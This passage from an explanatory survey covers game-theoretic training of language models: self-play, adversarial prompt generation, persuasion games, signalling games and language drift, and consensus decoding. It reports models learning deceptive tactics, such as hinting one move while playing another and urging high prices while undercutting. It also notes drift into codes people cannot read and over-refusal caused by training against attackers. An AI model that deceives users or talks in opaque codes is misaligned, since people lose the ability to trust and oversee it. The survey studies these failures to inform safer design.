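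Taking turns solves the problem in this case. Each switch raises the shared payoff, and since there are only four combinations, the switching has to stop at an equilibrium. That equilibrium may still be the one with a payoff of 0.7. Two models with a shared reward can also develop a code that people cannot read, a problem known as language drift in cooperative signalling games.

### Where convergence is provable

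The best results are for zero-sum games, because the players' interests meet at a single number. The highest payoff the model can secure against its worst opponent equals the lowest payoff to which an opponent can hold it:

*V*\* = max over π₂ of min over π₁ of *V*(π₁, π₂) = min over π₁ of max over π₂ of *V*(π₁, π₂).

There may be several equilibria, but all have the value *V*\*. Gemp, Patel and colleagues (2024) note in *Steering Language Models with Game-Theoretic Solvers* that the equilibria are also interchangeable. If the two players take their strategies from different equilibria, the resulting pair is still an equilibrium.

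This allows a calculation in which the target stands still. The rule for a fixed user averaged over the user's next messages *x*, weighted by their probabilities. For an opponent, replace that average with a minimum:

*Q*(*s*, *y*) = min over *x* of max over *y*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *y*′).

The opponent's current policy no longer appears, so changes to it don't matter. This simple version works when the players take turns and nothing is hidden. If they choose at the same time, as in matching pennies, each step requires solving a small game with randomised choices.

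Michael Littman's minimax-Q algorithm (1994) learns such values from play, and Barlier and colleagues report a proof that it reaches the equilibrium in self-play. Proofs of this kind require conditions, which for ordinary Q-learning are that the learner visits every state infinitely often and that its step sizes shrink neither too fast nor too slowly. A program can approximately meet the first condition when there are a thousand states, but a language model will never see most possible transcripts.

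General-sum games have no comparable general guarantee. Barlier and colleagues review the Nash-Q learning method, which needs restrictive conditions on the rewards. They also review a 2006 counterexample showing that *Q*-values don't always contain enough information to find an equilibrium. They cite two algorithms from 2015 with proofs for general-sum games, but one requires complete knowledge of the game and the other needs simulated transitions. They still describe guaranteed convergence with a practical algorithm as an open problem.

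A weaker result covers more games. A player's regret is how much better they would have done by using the best single policy throughout. Gemp and colleagues point out that if all players use algorithms that keep regret small, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium. This is a joint pattern of play in which nobody would gain by committing in advance to one fixed policy while the others kept to the pattern. In a two-player zero-sum game, the players' separate averages then form a Nash equilibrium. In other games, the pattern may rely on coordination between the players' choices, which is lost if each plays their own average independently.

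### The secret-number dialogue

Barlier and colleagues tested learning algorithms on a dialogue small enough to analyse. Two agents, representing a user and a dialogue system, each hold a secret number from 1 to 5, and each tries to learn the other's. An agent can ask whether the other's number is above or below the middle of the remaining range, and the other must answer truthfully. An agent can also guess the number. If the guess is correct, the guesser gains 1 point and the opponent loses 1. If it is wrong, the guesser loses 1 and the opponent gains 1.

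The agents sometimes mishear each other, as speech recognition systems do. With a fixed probability, an agent receives a different utterance from the one the other agent produced. Each utterance comes with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and a score above 0.5 means the agent probably heard correctly. An agent that mishears may answer the wrong question. The other agent can then ask again, so the agent that misheard loses almost a whole turn. Asking for confirmation avoids this but reduces the agent's reward by 0.2, which the opponent gains.

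An agent chooses its move based on who spoke last, what it heard, how confident it is, and how many numbers are still possible on each side. With two speakers, five kinds of utterance, four bands of confidence and five possible counts for each side, there are 2 × 5 × 4 × 5 × 5 = 1,000 states.

They compared three algorithms. Q-learning treats the other agent as part of the environment. WoLF-PHC, short for "win or learn fast" with policy hill-climbing, allows randomised choices and changes its policy four times faster when it is doing worse than its past average. This is meant to keep an agent that is doing well from changing much while the other adapts. Both learned in self-play over 500,000 dialogues. AGPI-Q learned from a fixed collection of 75,000 dialogues, using calculations in which one agent maximises the payoff and the other minimises it. Of the three, only AGPI-Q has been proved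 to converge to the equilibrium of a zero-sum game.

The error rate ranged from 0 to 0.4. Only the AGPI-Q agents asked for confirmation more often as errors became more common, as one would expect good players to do. The Q-learning agents never learned to use confirmation, and the length of their dialogues varied irregularly. The WoLF-PHC agents asked for confirmation most often, but they asked equally often at every error rate, including 0. The AGPI-Q agents also learned to guess at poor odds when the opponent was certain to win on the next turn.

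The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the algorithm from the effect of the data. The dialogues for AGPI-Q came from a hand-written policy mixed with random moves, and that policy already asked for confirmation whenever confidence fell below 0.5. The other two algorithms had to learn to do this. Giving all three the same dialogues would have separated the two effects.

More frequent confirmation under noise is also only indirect evidence that the agents reached an equilibrium. A direct test would freeze one agent, train a new opponent against it, and measure how much the new opponent gains over the old one. Barlier and colleagues instead conclude from theory that no improvement is possible. But their version of AGPI-Q estimates values with regression trees, so even a correct theorem would only show that the result is near an equilibrium.

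### One model in two roles

A language model's policy is too large to write in a table, so the training methods are approximate. Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, trained models on a word game called Adversarial Taboo. The attacker knows a target word, may not say it, and tries to get the defender to use it without noticing. The defender tries to work out the word and has one chance to name it. A program checks the text for the word, so nobody has to judge the result.

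Both players are the same model with different instructions. The attacker's total reward is 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw, and the defender's is the opposite. Later turns receive more of the reward because they affect the outcome more.

The model first imitated games played by GPT-4, because it couldn't reliably follow the rules otherwise. It then played against a copy of itself on about 50,000 target words. The update, called SPAG, used only the winner's moves, whether attacker or defender, and made them more likely. It also penalized the model for diverging from the copy and mixed in ordinary instruction data. Cheng and colleagues repeated the self-play and update three times.

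They mainly wanted to know whether the game improves reasoning elsewhere, which they measured with the geometric mean of scores on eight general benchmarks. For LLaMA-2-7B, the mean rose from 49.2 to 50.2 after imitation and to 52.6 after three rounds of self-play. Further instruction training without self-play brought the imitation model to 51.2, so self-play accounts for about 1.4 points. For the larger Baichuan-2-13B, the corresponding gap was about 1 point. Self-play on two cooperative guessing games left LLaMA-2 slightly below its starting score, although those games also covered fewer topics and used less data.

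The trained models also won more often against GPT-4 with every round, which shows that they became better at the game but not that they approached an equilibrium. A player can win more often against one opponent while becoming easier for another to exploit.

Learning only from winners doesn't remove the cycling either. In matching pennies, suppose both players start by showing heads 60% of the time, and in each round they learn to copy the moves they made in the games they won. After four rounds, both show heads about 16% of the time. After six, the matcher shows heads 4% of the time and the opponent 96%. A penalty for moving away from the previous policy slows these changes, but that previous policy changes too, so nothing pulls the players back toward showing heads half the time. SPAG's instruction data gives the model a fixed anchor, but there is no reason to expect that anchor to be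 near the equilibrium of a word game.

Cheng and colleagues also warn that they did not check whether the models had learned to bluff or cheat. Treating harmless questions with suspicion may help a defender do well at Taboo, but it would make an assistant worse.

### A program that searches for weak spots

In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) use a game closer to ordinary fine-tuning. One model writes prompts that expose weaknesses in another model's replies. The second model then learns to do better on those prompts, using scores from a reward model. The first model looks for new weaknesses, and the process repeats. The prompts therefore keep targeting the second model's current weaknesses, unlike a fixed list, which may miss many situations.

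Zheng and colleagues prove that, under assumptions they call mild, this process converges to a Nash equilibrium, and they report better generalisation in experiments. Such a proof concerns the game's payoffs, which here come from the reward model. If the reward model gives a high score to a bad reply, the prompt writer gains nothing by eliciting it. Both players can then be at equilibrium while a serious weakness remains.

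Training against such an opponent also changes the mix of training prompts. Suppose a model handles 99% of ordinary prompts well and fails on a rare type. A fixed sample of prompts contains few examples of that type, but a good prompt writer will produce mostly those. The model then improves where it is weakest, but its training data stops resembling what users normally write.

### Persuaders and resisters

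*Battling against Tough Resister* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) uses self-play for conversations in which two people want different things, such as a buyer bargaining with a seller, someone arguing with the writer of hateful messages, or a fundraiser asking for a donation. The method, GAIA, has a persuader and a resister. Each consists of a planner that chooses a strategy from a short list, such as proposing a price or asking for information, and a language model that puts the strategy into words. Only the planners learn, and they are much smaller than the language models.

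The persuader's reward measures how good a deal it got, how much the hostility fell, or whether the other side agreed to donate. Failure subtracts 1 from the reward, and every turn subtracts 0.1. The resister's reward is the negative of the persuader's. After each conversation, a standard reinforcement learning rule makes each planner's choices more or less likely according to the reward that followed. The persuader trains against a pool of resisters of different strengths.

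GAIA tests whether the two policies form an ε-Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than ε by changing only its own policy. The program trains only the persuader for a while and records how much the persuader gains, then does the same with the resister. If both gains are small enough, training stops.

Testing each side separately is the right idea, but the test can only reveal improvements that the learning algorithm finds. If the persuader gains nothing after a short period of training, it might still find a better policy with more time or a different method. The test also covers only the listed strategies, so a resister that could change its wording as well might still gain a lot.

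In tests against a language model without a planner, GAIA succeeded in 69.3% of bargaining conversations, compared with 65.9% for the next best method. The rates were 64.3% and 60.1% for hateful messages, and 56.2% and 52.8% for donations. Training against a resister that learns helped more than the equilibrium check did. Removing the resister's planner from training lowered success in bargaining by 5.7 points, while removing the check lowered it by 2.1. Five people also bargained with the systems, and other volunteers judged that GAIA had persuaded the bargainers in 59% of conversations, compared with 54% and 48% for its two closest competitors.

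Wang and colleagues suggest that an equilibrium helps buyer and seller find a nearly fair price, but the payoffs don't support this. The game is zero-sum, so when no sale takes place, the buyer gets −1 and the seller gets +1. A good deal for the buyer gives the seller a negative payoff, and even a poor deal for the buyer gives the seller much less than 1. A seller trained on these payoffs therefore does best by never selling. Real bargaining is a general-sum game in which both sides usually prefer some range of prices to no deal. Treating it as zero-sum simplifies the mathematics and produces tough opponents for practice, but the equilibrium doesn't describe how real sellers behave.

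### An opponent who stands still

In *GameTalk*, Conchello Vendrell, Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to get better results in games through conversation. Only one side learns, because the model plays against a fixed copy of itself. Training therefore aims at a best reply to that copy, as it would with a simulator that doesn't learn. This makes *GameTalk* a useful comparison for self-play.

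The players talk before making their moves. In rock-paper-scissors, each can hint at what it will play. In a pricing game, two sellers choose prices over several rounds and the cheaper one gets all the customers. In a bargaining game, a buyer and a seller have to agree on a quantity and a price. The learner's reward is its result in the game plus two bonuses, one for natural-sounding language and one for leverage. Leverage is the highest payoff the learner could get given what the opponent is about to do, so the bonus rewards talk that makes the opponent easier to exploit.

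Two of the three update methods split a conversation at one point and compare the endings, as REFUEL does, but with several branches instead of two. The third trains on every turn of the most successful conversations. Comparing branches worked better.

After training, the model won up to 73% of rock-paper-scissors games, compared with 31% before. This is far from equilibrium play, in which both players choose at random and each wins a third of the time. The model hints at one move and plays another, which works as long as the opponent acts on the hints, but an opponent that was also learning would stop doing so.

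In the pricing game, the best-trained model argued for high prices while setting a lower price itself. Its normalised earnings rose from −0.12 to 0.44, slightly below the 0.5 that each seller would get from perfect cooperation. Conchello Vendrell and colleagues also found that rewarding the model for predicting its opponent improved its predictions but worsened its results. In a version of rock-paper-scissors where the learner could not play paper, it won 42% of games with the game reward alone, 21% with a bonus for prediction and 56% with a bonus for leverage. They didn't test the strategies on people, who might see through them sooner or fall for them just as easily.

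### Computing an equilibrium and steering by it

Gemp and colleagues keep the model's parameters fixed. They turn a dialogue into a game tree in which each action is an instruction to the language model, such as "use a submissive tone". The model writes a message that follows the instruction, and another language model scores the finished dialogue for each player. A standard solver then computes how often to use each instruction at each point, and the chosen instruction goes into the model's prompt. The solver reduces regret over many passes through the tree and keeps track of the average policy, so cycling in the latest policy is not a problem.

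They applied this to debating, scheduling meetings and trading fruit. In 200 generated games of each kind, they measured how much a player gains by adopting the solver's advice when neither player is using it yet. They also measured how much the players could gain by abandoning the advice once both follow it. This second measure, called NashConv, is zero at a Nash equilibrium.

| Game | Gain from adopting the advice | Gain still available after both adopt it |
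|---|---|---|
| Debate | 0.106 | 0.024 |
| Scheduling meetings | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| Trading fruit | 0.038 | 0.009 |

Adopting the advice yields about four times the gain that remains. This is better evidence of an approximate equilibrium than any of the self-play experiments on language models, because the solver can compare every alternative in the tree.

The tree has to be small for this to work, so it contains only a few instructions, a few turns and some of the messages the model could write. Gemp and colleagues also tried a method that adds new instructions. Starting from tones such as "calm" and "assertive", it added "angry", then "relaxed", then "enthusiastic", each an approximate best reply to the previous mixture of tones. The resulting equilibrium still covers only tones, so a player who could reveal a new fact or refuse to continue might do better.

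The instructions also do not fully control the text. In the debates, a classifier recognised the intended style of argument in 75 of 100 messages. Gemp and colleagues also trained a small network to predict the solver's advice in new games. When players could choose between a model with this network and one without it, at the approximate equilibrium they chose the one with the network about 76% of the time for trading fruit, but only 44% for scheduling meetings.

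### Does training end at an equilibrium?

Liu and colleagues suggest that the user and the model reach a Nash equilibrium if both learn by playing each other. This is true almost by definition if both policies stop changing and each learner has found its best reply to the other.

Either condition can fail. In matching pennies, the learners always find their best replies and never stop changing. A neural network can stop changing because small adjustments no longer help, even though a very different policy would do better. A developer who ends training when the budget runs out learns little about whether either condition holds.

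In a zero-sum game, some algorithms can guarantee that the average policy approaches an equilibrium, or that the latest policy does if a penalty or other device stops the cycling. In a finite common-interest game, alternating exact best replies also leads to an equilibrium, though possibly a bad one. In negotiations and other games where the two sides' interests partly conflict, a claim to have reached an equilibrium needs either a special proof or a direct test of how much each side could still gain by changing only its own policy.

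An assistant trained to an exact equilibrium with a user model may still work poorly for real people. If they play differently from the user model, the assistant may serve them worse than one trained on a rough but realistic simulator.

### The price of preparing for an enemy

Zero-sum games are an exception, because a model that plays its half of the equilibrium gets a payoff of at least *V*\* on average, whatever the user does. The developer doesn't need to guess a user policy, so this guarantee also covers attackers who behave in ways nobody has recorded. But *V*\* is only a minimum, and most users are not trying to minimize the model's payoff.

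In this example, an ordinary person and an attacker would word a request in exactly the same way. The model can answer fully, give a careful partial answer or refuse. The model's payoffs below are invented.

| | Ordinary user | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | −4 |
| Partial answer | 0.7 | −0.5 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 |

If the model trains only against an attacker, it learns to refuse, because 0 is the highest payoff it can get. But if only 1% of the people who send this request are attackers, a full answer has an average payoff of 0.95, a partial answer about 0.69 and a refusal 0, so the model has learned the worst of the three responses. Refusal is the best choice only when more than 58% of the senders are attackers.

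The attacker's game has no penalty for refusing an ordinary user, and adding one only partly solves the problem. If a needless refusal loses the model 1 point and the opponent can send either an ordinary request or an attack, the model's equilibrium policy is to refuse about 55% of the time and give a partial answer otherwise. It refuses less, but the opponent still attacks in 77% of conversations, so the model is trained for a much higher share of attacks than it will get from real users. Better scoring helps most with requests that are clearly harmless from their wording, because a prompt writer looking for low scores would have a reason to expose unnecessary refusals of them.

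A better design lets the opponent control only the attacks. If *h* is the share of conversations with attackers, the model maximises

(1 − *h*) · (average payoff with ordinary users) + *h* · (payoff against the worst attacker).

The first term doesn't depend on what the attacker does, so the game between model and attacker is still zero-sum and the minimax results still apply. In the example where refusals carry no penalty, the model would answer fully if *h* is below about 8%, give partial answers up to 58%, and refuse above that. SPAG's mix of game play and ordinary instruction data resembles this design, although Cheng and colleagues added the instruction data to preserve general language ability.

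The developer then has to choose *h*, and counting users is not enough. Attackers can try the same request hundreds of times with small changes and share whatever works, so a small group may account for a large part of the attempts. Refusals also push ordinary users away, which raises the share of attackers among those who remain.

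## Signalling games when model and user want the same thing

An attacker gains when the model fails, but most people who ask a model for information want the same thing as its developer, which is for them to act on the truth. Even with no conflict of interest, the model and the user have to attach the same meanings to words. Rewarding them for success doesn't guarantee that they use the ordinary meanings.

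### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced signalling games in 1969 to explain how words can get their meaning by convention. Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe the basic form in *Some dynamics of signaling games*. A sender knows the state of the world and chooses a message. A receiver sees only the message and chooses an act. Exactly one act is right in each state, and both players get a payoff of 1 if the receiver chooses it and 0 otherwise.

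Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, starts from the smallest interesting case, with two equally likely states, two messages and two acts. Suppose a model has looked up whether a user's train leaves from the north or the south platform. It writes "north" or "south", and the user walks to one of the platforms. Let σ(*m* | *s*) be the probability that the model writes message *m* in state *s*, and ρ(*a* | *m*) the probability that the user chooses act *a* after reading *m*. If *a*ₛ is the right act in state *s*, the expected payoff to both is

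*U*(σ, ρ) = ½ Σ σ(*m* | *s*) · ρ(*a*ₛ | *m*), summed over both states and both messages.

Without randomising, each player has four strategies.

| | User goes where the message says | User goes to the other platform | User always goes north | User always goes south |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model names the right platform | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Model names the wrong platform | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Model always writes "north" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
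| Model always writes "south" | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two cells with a payoff of 1 are separating equilibria, also called signalling systems. If either player alone changes strategy, the payoff falls. Words have their ordinary meanings in one equilibrium, while in the other the model writes "south" for a train from the north platform and the user understands it that way.

Babbling is an equilibrium too. If the model always writes "north" and the user always walks north, they succeed half the time. Neither can do better by changing strategy alone, because the message contains no information and the user ignores it. But some changes by one player don't lower the success rate, so learners can drift away from babbling.

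Babbling is more attractive when one state is common. If 90% of trains leave from the north platform, a user who always walks north succeeds 90% of the time, and perfect communication raises that by only 10 percentage points.

### What simple learners reach

In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) study a very simple learning rule. The sender has an urn for each state, filled with balls labelled with messages. The receiver has an urn for each message, filled with balls labelled with acts. Each player draws a ball from the relevant urn, sends the message or performs the act on it, and puts it back. If they succeed, each adds another ball of the same kind to that urn; otherwise the urns stay the same.

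If every urn starts with one ball of each kind, one success in the train example raises the probability that the model repeats that message in that state from 1/2 to 2/3. The players don't need to reason about each other, or even know that another player exists.

Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that this rule leads to perfect communication in the long run when there are two equally likely states. By symmetry, it is equally likely to reach either of the two signalling systems.

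Hu and colleagues prove that, with more states, the payoff rises on average and converges, but not always to the maximum. For example, if there is also an east platform, the model might write "north" for both north and south trains, and "south" or "east" at random for east trains. The user guesses between the north and south platforms after reading "north", and takes both other words to mean east. They succeed on all east trains and half of the rest, for a payoff of 2/3.

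Neither player can improve on this alone. If the model writes "south" for a south train, the user walks east. If the user starts to read "south" as south, they miss some east trains. Game theorists call this a partial pooling equilibrium, because some states share a message. To escape, the model would have to stop writing "south" for east trains and start writing it for south trains, and the user would have to change how they read it. Hu and colleagues prove that urn learning has a positive probability of ending in each pattern of this kind.

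The replicator dynamics give similar results. They are a standard model of evolution in which a strategy spreads through a population when it earns more than average and declines when it earns less. Huttegger and colleagues report that with two equally likely states, essentially every starting point leads to a signalling system. If one of the two states is more likely, some starting points lead to receivers who ignore the message and always choose the act for that state. With three or more states, some starting points lead to partial pooling.

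Occasional random changes can free a population from these traps. *Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) models a finite population whose members usually copy the most successful language but occasionally change their own at random. When such changes are rare enough, the population spends almost all its time agreed on an efficient language. Random changes still eventually move it from one efficient language to another, because all efficient languages are equally good.

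A different learning rule can also avoid partial pooling. In *Coordination Games with Sequential Stochastic Learning and Language Emergence* (2025), Shearer gives the sender an urn for each message, filled with balls that name states. The sender draws from the urns in a fixed order and sends the first message whose ball names the current state. Once a message is tied to one state, its urn rarely yields any other, so the sender comes to use different messages for the other states. Shearer proves that this rule reaches a perfect code for any number of states, however unequal their probabilities. In simulations, different runs often ended with different codes.

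A language model doesn't learn by drawing from urns, and pre-training has already given its words meanings, so these theorems don't predict how fine-tuning will go. But they show two separate problems. Players who learn from success may settle on an inefficient code, which better learning rules can prevent. Even with better rules, they may settle on a code that works perfectly for them but that nobody else understands.

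### Why success does not favour English

Take any pair of policies (σ, ρ) and any relabelling *f* that replaces each message with another, one for one. Let the new sender write *f*(*m*) wherever the old one wrote *m*, and let the new receiver treat *f*(*m*) as the old one treated *m*:

σ′(*f*(*m*) | *s*) = σ(*m* | *s*) and ρ′(*a* | *f*(*m*)) = ρ(*a* | *m*).

The sum for *U*(σ′, ρ′) then contains the same terms as the sum for *U*(σ, ρ) in a different order, so every relabelling has the same payoff.

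With *N* states and *N* messages, there are *N*! perfect codes. For ten states that is 3,628,800, and ordinary English is only one of them. When two models are both free to change, a reward for success is the same for every perfect code, so longer training doesn't favour English. If they end up speaking English, something else must have caused it, such as their starting policies, human examples or a partner who already speaks English and doesn't change.

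Two models that each learned a perfect code with a different partner may misinterpret each other's signals. If their codes are random, they agree on average on one state in *N*, which is no better than guessing. A model that swaps "north" and "south" does even worse with an ordinary user, because it sends every traveller to the wrong platform.

### Language drift

In practice, this problem takes the form of language drift. The risk is greatest when both sides learn together, as in Papangelis and colleagues' *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (2019), because both can then change what a word means. Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman's *Multi-agent communication meets natural language* (2020) discusses drift.

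One remedy is to train the listener on human language first and then freeze it. The listener then keeps connecting "red" with red things, so the speaker can't give the word a new meaning through training. But *Calibrate your listeners! Robust communication-based training for pragmatic speakers* (Wang, White and colleagues, 2021) found that drift can occur even then.

In one experiment, a speaker described one of three pictures of coloured shapes and a listener had to pick it out. Listeners were first trained on correct captions. A speaker was then trained to maximise the probability that one frozen listener chose the right picture, and was tested with a listener it had not been trained with.

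With a vocabulary of 15 tokens, the speaker succeeded in 90% of new games with its own listener and 80% with a new listener. With the roughly 51,000 tokens used by the language model GPT-2, it succeeded in 94% with its own listener but only 36% with the new one. Guessing would succeed in 33%. About 1% of the tokens it wrote were words from the captions.

Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the listener's overconfidence. The listener had never seen most of the 51,000 tokens, but it made confident choices when it received them. The speaker found strings that happened to trigger the right choice, but these strings meant nothing to a listener with different parameters.

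To fix this, they train the speaker with several listeners and reward it for the average probability the listeners give to the right picture. The listeners were trained on different data and started from different random parameters. They agree about real captions but tend to disagree about nonsense. If a meaningless string leads one of three listeners to give the target probability 1 and the other two to give it 0, the speaker's reward is only 1/3.

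As the number of listeners grew, the gap between familiar and new listeners closed. With 30 listeners, the share of tokens from the captions rose to about 48%, so the speaker's language was much closer to the captions but still far from ordinary English. All the test listeners were models, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would have understood the descriptions. Imitating many listeners by randomly switching off parts of a single one took less computation but did not help.

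Developers can also penalize the players for moving away from a reference policy. Suppose that in the two-platform game, each player's reference policy uses words in their ordinary sense with probability 0.9 and in the swapped sense with probability 0.1. Each player's penalty is τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its policy from its reference. If a player always uses the same sense, that divergence is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the reference gives to that sense. The penalty is therefore 0.105τ for always using the ordinary sense and 2.303τ for always using the swapped sense.

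With τ = 0.1, the ordinary code gives each player about 0.99 and the swapped code about 0.77. The codes no longer tie, but the swapped one is still very close to an equilibrium. A player who alone returned to ordinary meanings would reduce their penalty by 0.22 but lose the whole payoff of 1. In this example, the swapped equilibrium disappears only when τ exceeds about 0.18. With a weaker penalty, keeping the ordinary code depends on training starting near the reference and staying there.

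The choice of reference also matters. The reference in the example depends on which platform is right. A general language model that measures only how natural a message sounds would score "north" and "south" equally, so swapping them would incur no penalty. Penalties of this kind can keep messages fluent while their meanings change.

### Reasoning from ordinary meanings

Rational speech act models, which Frank and Goodman introduced in 2012, avoid the problem by starting from a listener who takes words literally. The speaker chooses a message by considering what this listener would conclude from it, and a more sophisticated listener interprets the message by considering why the speaker chose it.

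For example, suppose a coding assistant reports either "some tests passed" or "all tests passed", and it is equally likely that only some of the tests passed or that all of them did. "Some" is literally true in both cases, so the literal listener who hears it gives each a probability of 1/2. "All" is true only if every test passed, so the literal listener who hears it is certain that every test passed.

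In the simplest version, the speaker picks each message in proportion to the probability that the literal listener will give to the true state. If every test passed, those probabilities are 1/2 for "some" and 1 for "all", so the speaker says "some" with probability 1/3 and "all" with probability 2/3. If only some passed, the speaker always says "some". A listener who knows this and hears "some" can use Bayes' rule to get the probability that at least one test failed:

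1 / (1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

The user learns more than the words literally mean. A code with the meanings swapped can't arise, because all the reasoning starts from fixed literal meanings. But someone has to specify those meanings, which is difficult for things like the tone of a paragraph or an irrelevant detail that makes an answer sound well informed.

### Training a model to sound as sure as it should

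*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) also models a listener, but uses a language model in that role. The message is how the speaker presents an answer, including its tone, detail and any explicit statements of confidence. The listener decides whether to accept or reject the answer. The state is whether the answer is correct, which the speaker may only partly know.

The procedure has four steps:

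1. Mistral-7B, a small open model, wrote ten answers to each of 10,000 trivia questions. A program compared each answer with the reference answers.
2. A second copy of Mistral-7B, playing the listener, gave the probability that it would accept each answer. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues first removed the answer itself from the text, so that the listener would judge how sure the speaker sounded and not what it knew about the subject. Probabilities above 0.66, the median in the training data, counted as acceptance.
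3. They paired answers to the same question and marked which one was better. Accepted correct answers and rejected incorrect ones ranked equally high, rejected correct answers came next, and accepted incorrect answers came last. The 10,000 questions yielded about 14,000 such pairs.
4. They fine-tuned the speaker with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred answer in each pair relative to the other.

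Lewis's payoffs would be the same for both kinds of error, but this ranking makes it worse for the listener to believe a falsehood than to doubt a truth. The listener never changes, so the speaker is learning a strategy for a fixed simulated user.

After training, the simulated listener was better at distinguishing Mistral-7B's correct answers from its incorrect ones. The probability that it gave a randomly chosen correct answer a higher acceptance score than a randomly chosen incorrect one rose from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.74. Training on correctness alone raised it only to 0.58. The model also declined to answer 25% of questions, up from 1%, although the training data contained no examples of declining.

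Stengel-Eskin and colleagues then showed people the model's answers to 100 questions, from before and after training. They left out cases where the reader already knew the answer.

| Answer and reader's decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Correct, rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Incorrect, accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Incorrect, rejected | 10 | 24 |

After training, readers accepted 47% fewer incorrect answers and almost as many correct ones as before. If accepting an incorrect answer and rejecting a correct one count as equally bad, as in Lewis's game, readers made the right decision in 52% of cases before training and 69% after. Rejecting every answer would have been right about 53% of the time in both cases, so the original model's apparent confidence was no use to its readers.

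The test had only five readers. Different people judged each model's answers, so part of the difference may come from how trusting they were. Some of the correctly rejected answers may also have been plain admissions of ignorance. Still, the result is much stronger evidence than a better score with the simulated listener, because it shows that people understood the new cues.

LACIE uses a single frozen listener, which was not enough to prevent drift in Wang and colleagues' experiment. LACIE probably did better partly because its training answers all came from an ordinary language model. The speaker learned to prefer some of these answers over others, and could not try out nonsense strings on the listener.

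People may also dislike the new style. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, the trained model gave the right answer with 100% confidence and added "Duh." Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that users may find this annoying, but the payoff used in training doesn't measure this.

### The consensus game

*The Consensus Game* (Jacob, Shen and colleagues, 2023) uses a signalling game without a user. The paper starts from the observation that a language model can give contradictory results depending on whether it is asked to answer a question or to judge whether a given answer is correct. For example, the model may produce an answer that it then judges to be wrong.

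The game turns these two uses of the model into players, a generator and a discriminator. Both have the same list of candidate answers. A random draw gives the generator the signal "correct" or "incorrect", each with probability 1/2. The generator picks an answer to match, and the discriminator sees the answer and guesses what the signal was. Both get 1 if the guess is right and 0 otherwise. With *v* for the signal and *y* for the answer, the expected payoff to each is

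½ Σ π_G(*y* | *v*) · π_D(*v* | *y*), summed over both signals and all answers.

This is Lewis's game with answers as the messages, so relabelling is a problem here too. Jacob and colleagues illustrate this with a question about Barack Obama's birthplace. If the generator answers "Nairobi" when asked to be correct and "Honolulu" when asked to be incorrect, and the discriminator interprets the answers accordingly, both receive the full payoff.

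They therefore subtract from each player's payoff a penalty equal to λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the player's policy from its initial policy. The initial policies come from the model's own probabilities when it writes or judges answers. The generator's initial policy compares how likely the model is to write an answer when asked for a correct one with how likely it is to write the same answer when asked for an incorrect one. This prevents an answer from ranking highly just because its words are common.

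The players then adjust their policies over many rounds. Each one replies to the average of the other's past policies while staying close to its own initial policy. After many rounds, the generator's policy is approximately

π_G(*y* | *v*) ∝ π_G⁽¹⁾(*y* | *v*) · exp(*Q*(*y*, *v*)/λ),

where π_G⁽¹⁾ is its initial policy and *Q*(*y*, *v*) is half the average probability with which the discriminator has matched answer *y* to signal *v*. *Q* lies between 0 and 1/2. Jacob and colleagues set λ to 0.1, so full support from the discriminator can multiply an answer's odds by up to *e*⁵, or about 148, compared with an answer that has no support. The initial policy guides the outcome, but the discriminator can overturn even a strong initial preference.

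At the end of the game, either player's policy can rank the answers. The method leaves the model's weights unchanged and alters only decoding, the step that turns the model's probabilities into an answer. Both players are the same model used in different ways, and no person takes part in the game or judges the result.

Jacob and colleagues tested the method on two small LLaMA models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on several multiple-choice tests. "Adjusted generator" means the generator's policy before any play.

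| Test | Model size | Plain generator | Adjusted generator | Discriminator alone | Discriminator after the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic subjects) | 7 billion | 30.4 | 30.5 | 40.4 | 39.9 |
| MMLU | 13 billion | 41.7 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 45.1 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 13 billion | 51.9 | 59.3 | 48.5 | 61.4 |
| RACE-High (reading comprehension) | 13 billion | 47.9 | 58.9 | 55.1 | 62.8 |
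| HHH (helpful, honest and harmless replies) | 13 billion | 60.2 | 57.9 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

The game usually matched or beat the better of its two starting policies, but on some benchmarks most of the gain over the plain generator came from the adjustment made before the game began. On ARC-Challenge, the adjustment accounted for 7.4 of the 9.5 points gained and the game for the other 2.1. On RACE-High, the game accounted for 3.9 of the 14.9 points.

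HHH, the test closest to what an assistant has to do, is the exception. The discriminator alone chose the better reply 69.2% of the time, but after the game this fell to 61.1%. Different penalty strengths raised the game's accuracy to 70.6%, so the result depends on how strongly the penalty keeps each player close to its initial policy. On school mathematics problems, the game did about as well as a majority vote among 20 sampled solutions.

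Agreement between the players doesn't make an answer true. If the model has learned a false belief from its training data, it may both write the false answer and judge it correct. The game would then strengthen the mistake. The game helps only when asking the model to write an answer and asking it to judge one give different results, and one result is closer to the truth.

### A rival decoding game

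Zhang, Zang and Kainz (2024), in *Truth or Deceit?*, object that the consensus game has many equilibria, that its search is slow and unstable, and that it is not guaranteed to converge. In their alternative, the Bayesian decoding game, a generator and a verifier try to agree on a ranking of the candidate answers. Each player responds to the other's latest policy instead of the average of all earlier ones. The payoff also penalises the largest difference between the probabilities the two players give to an answer.

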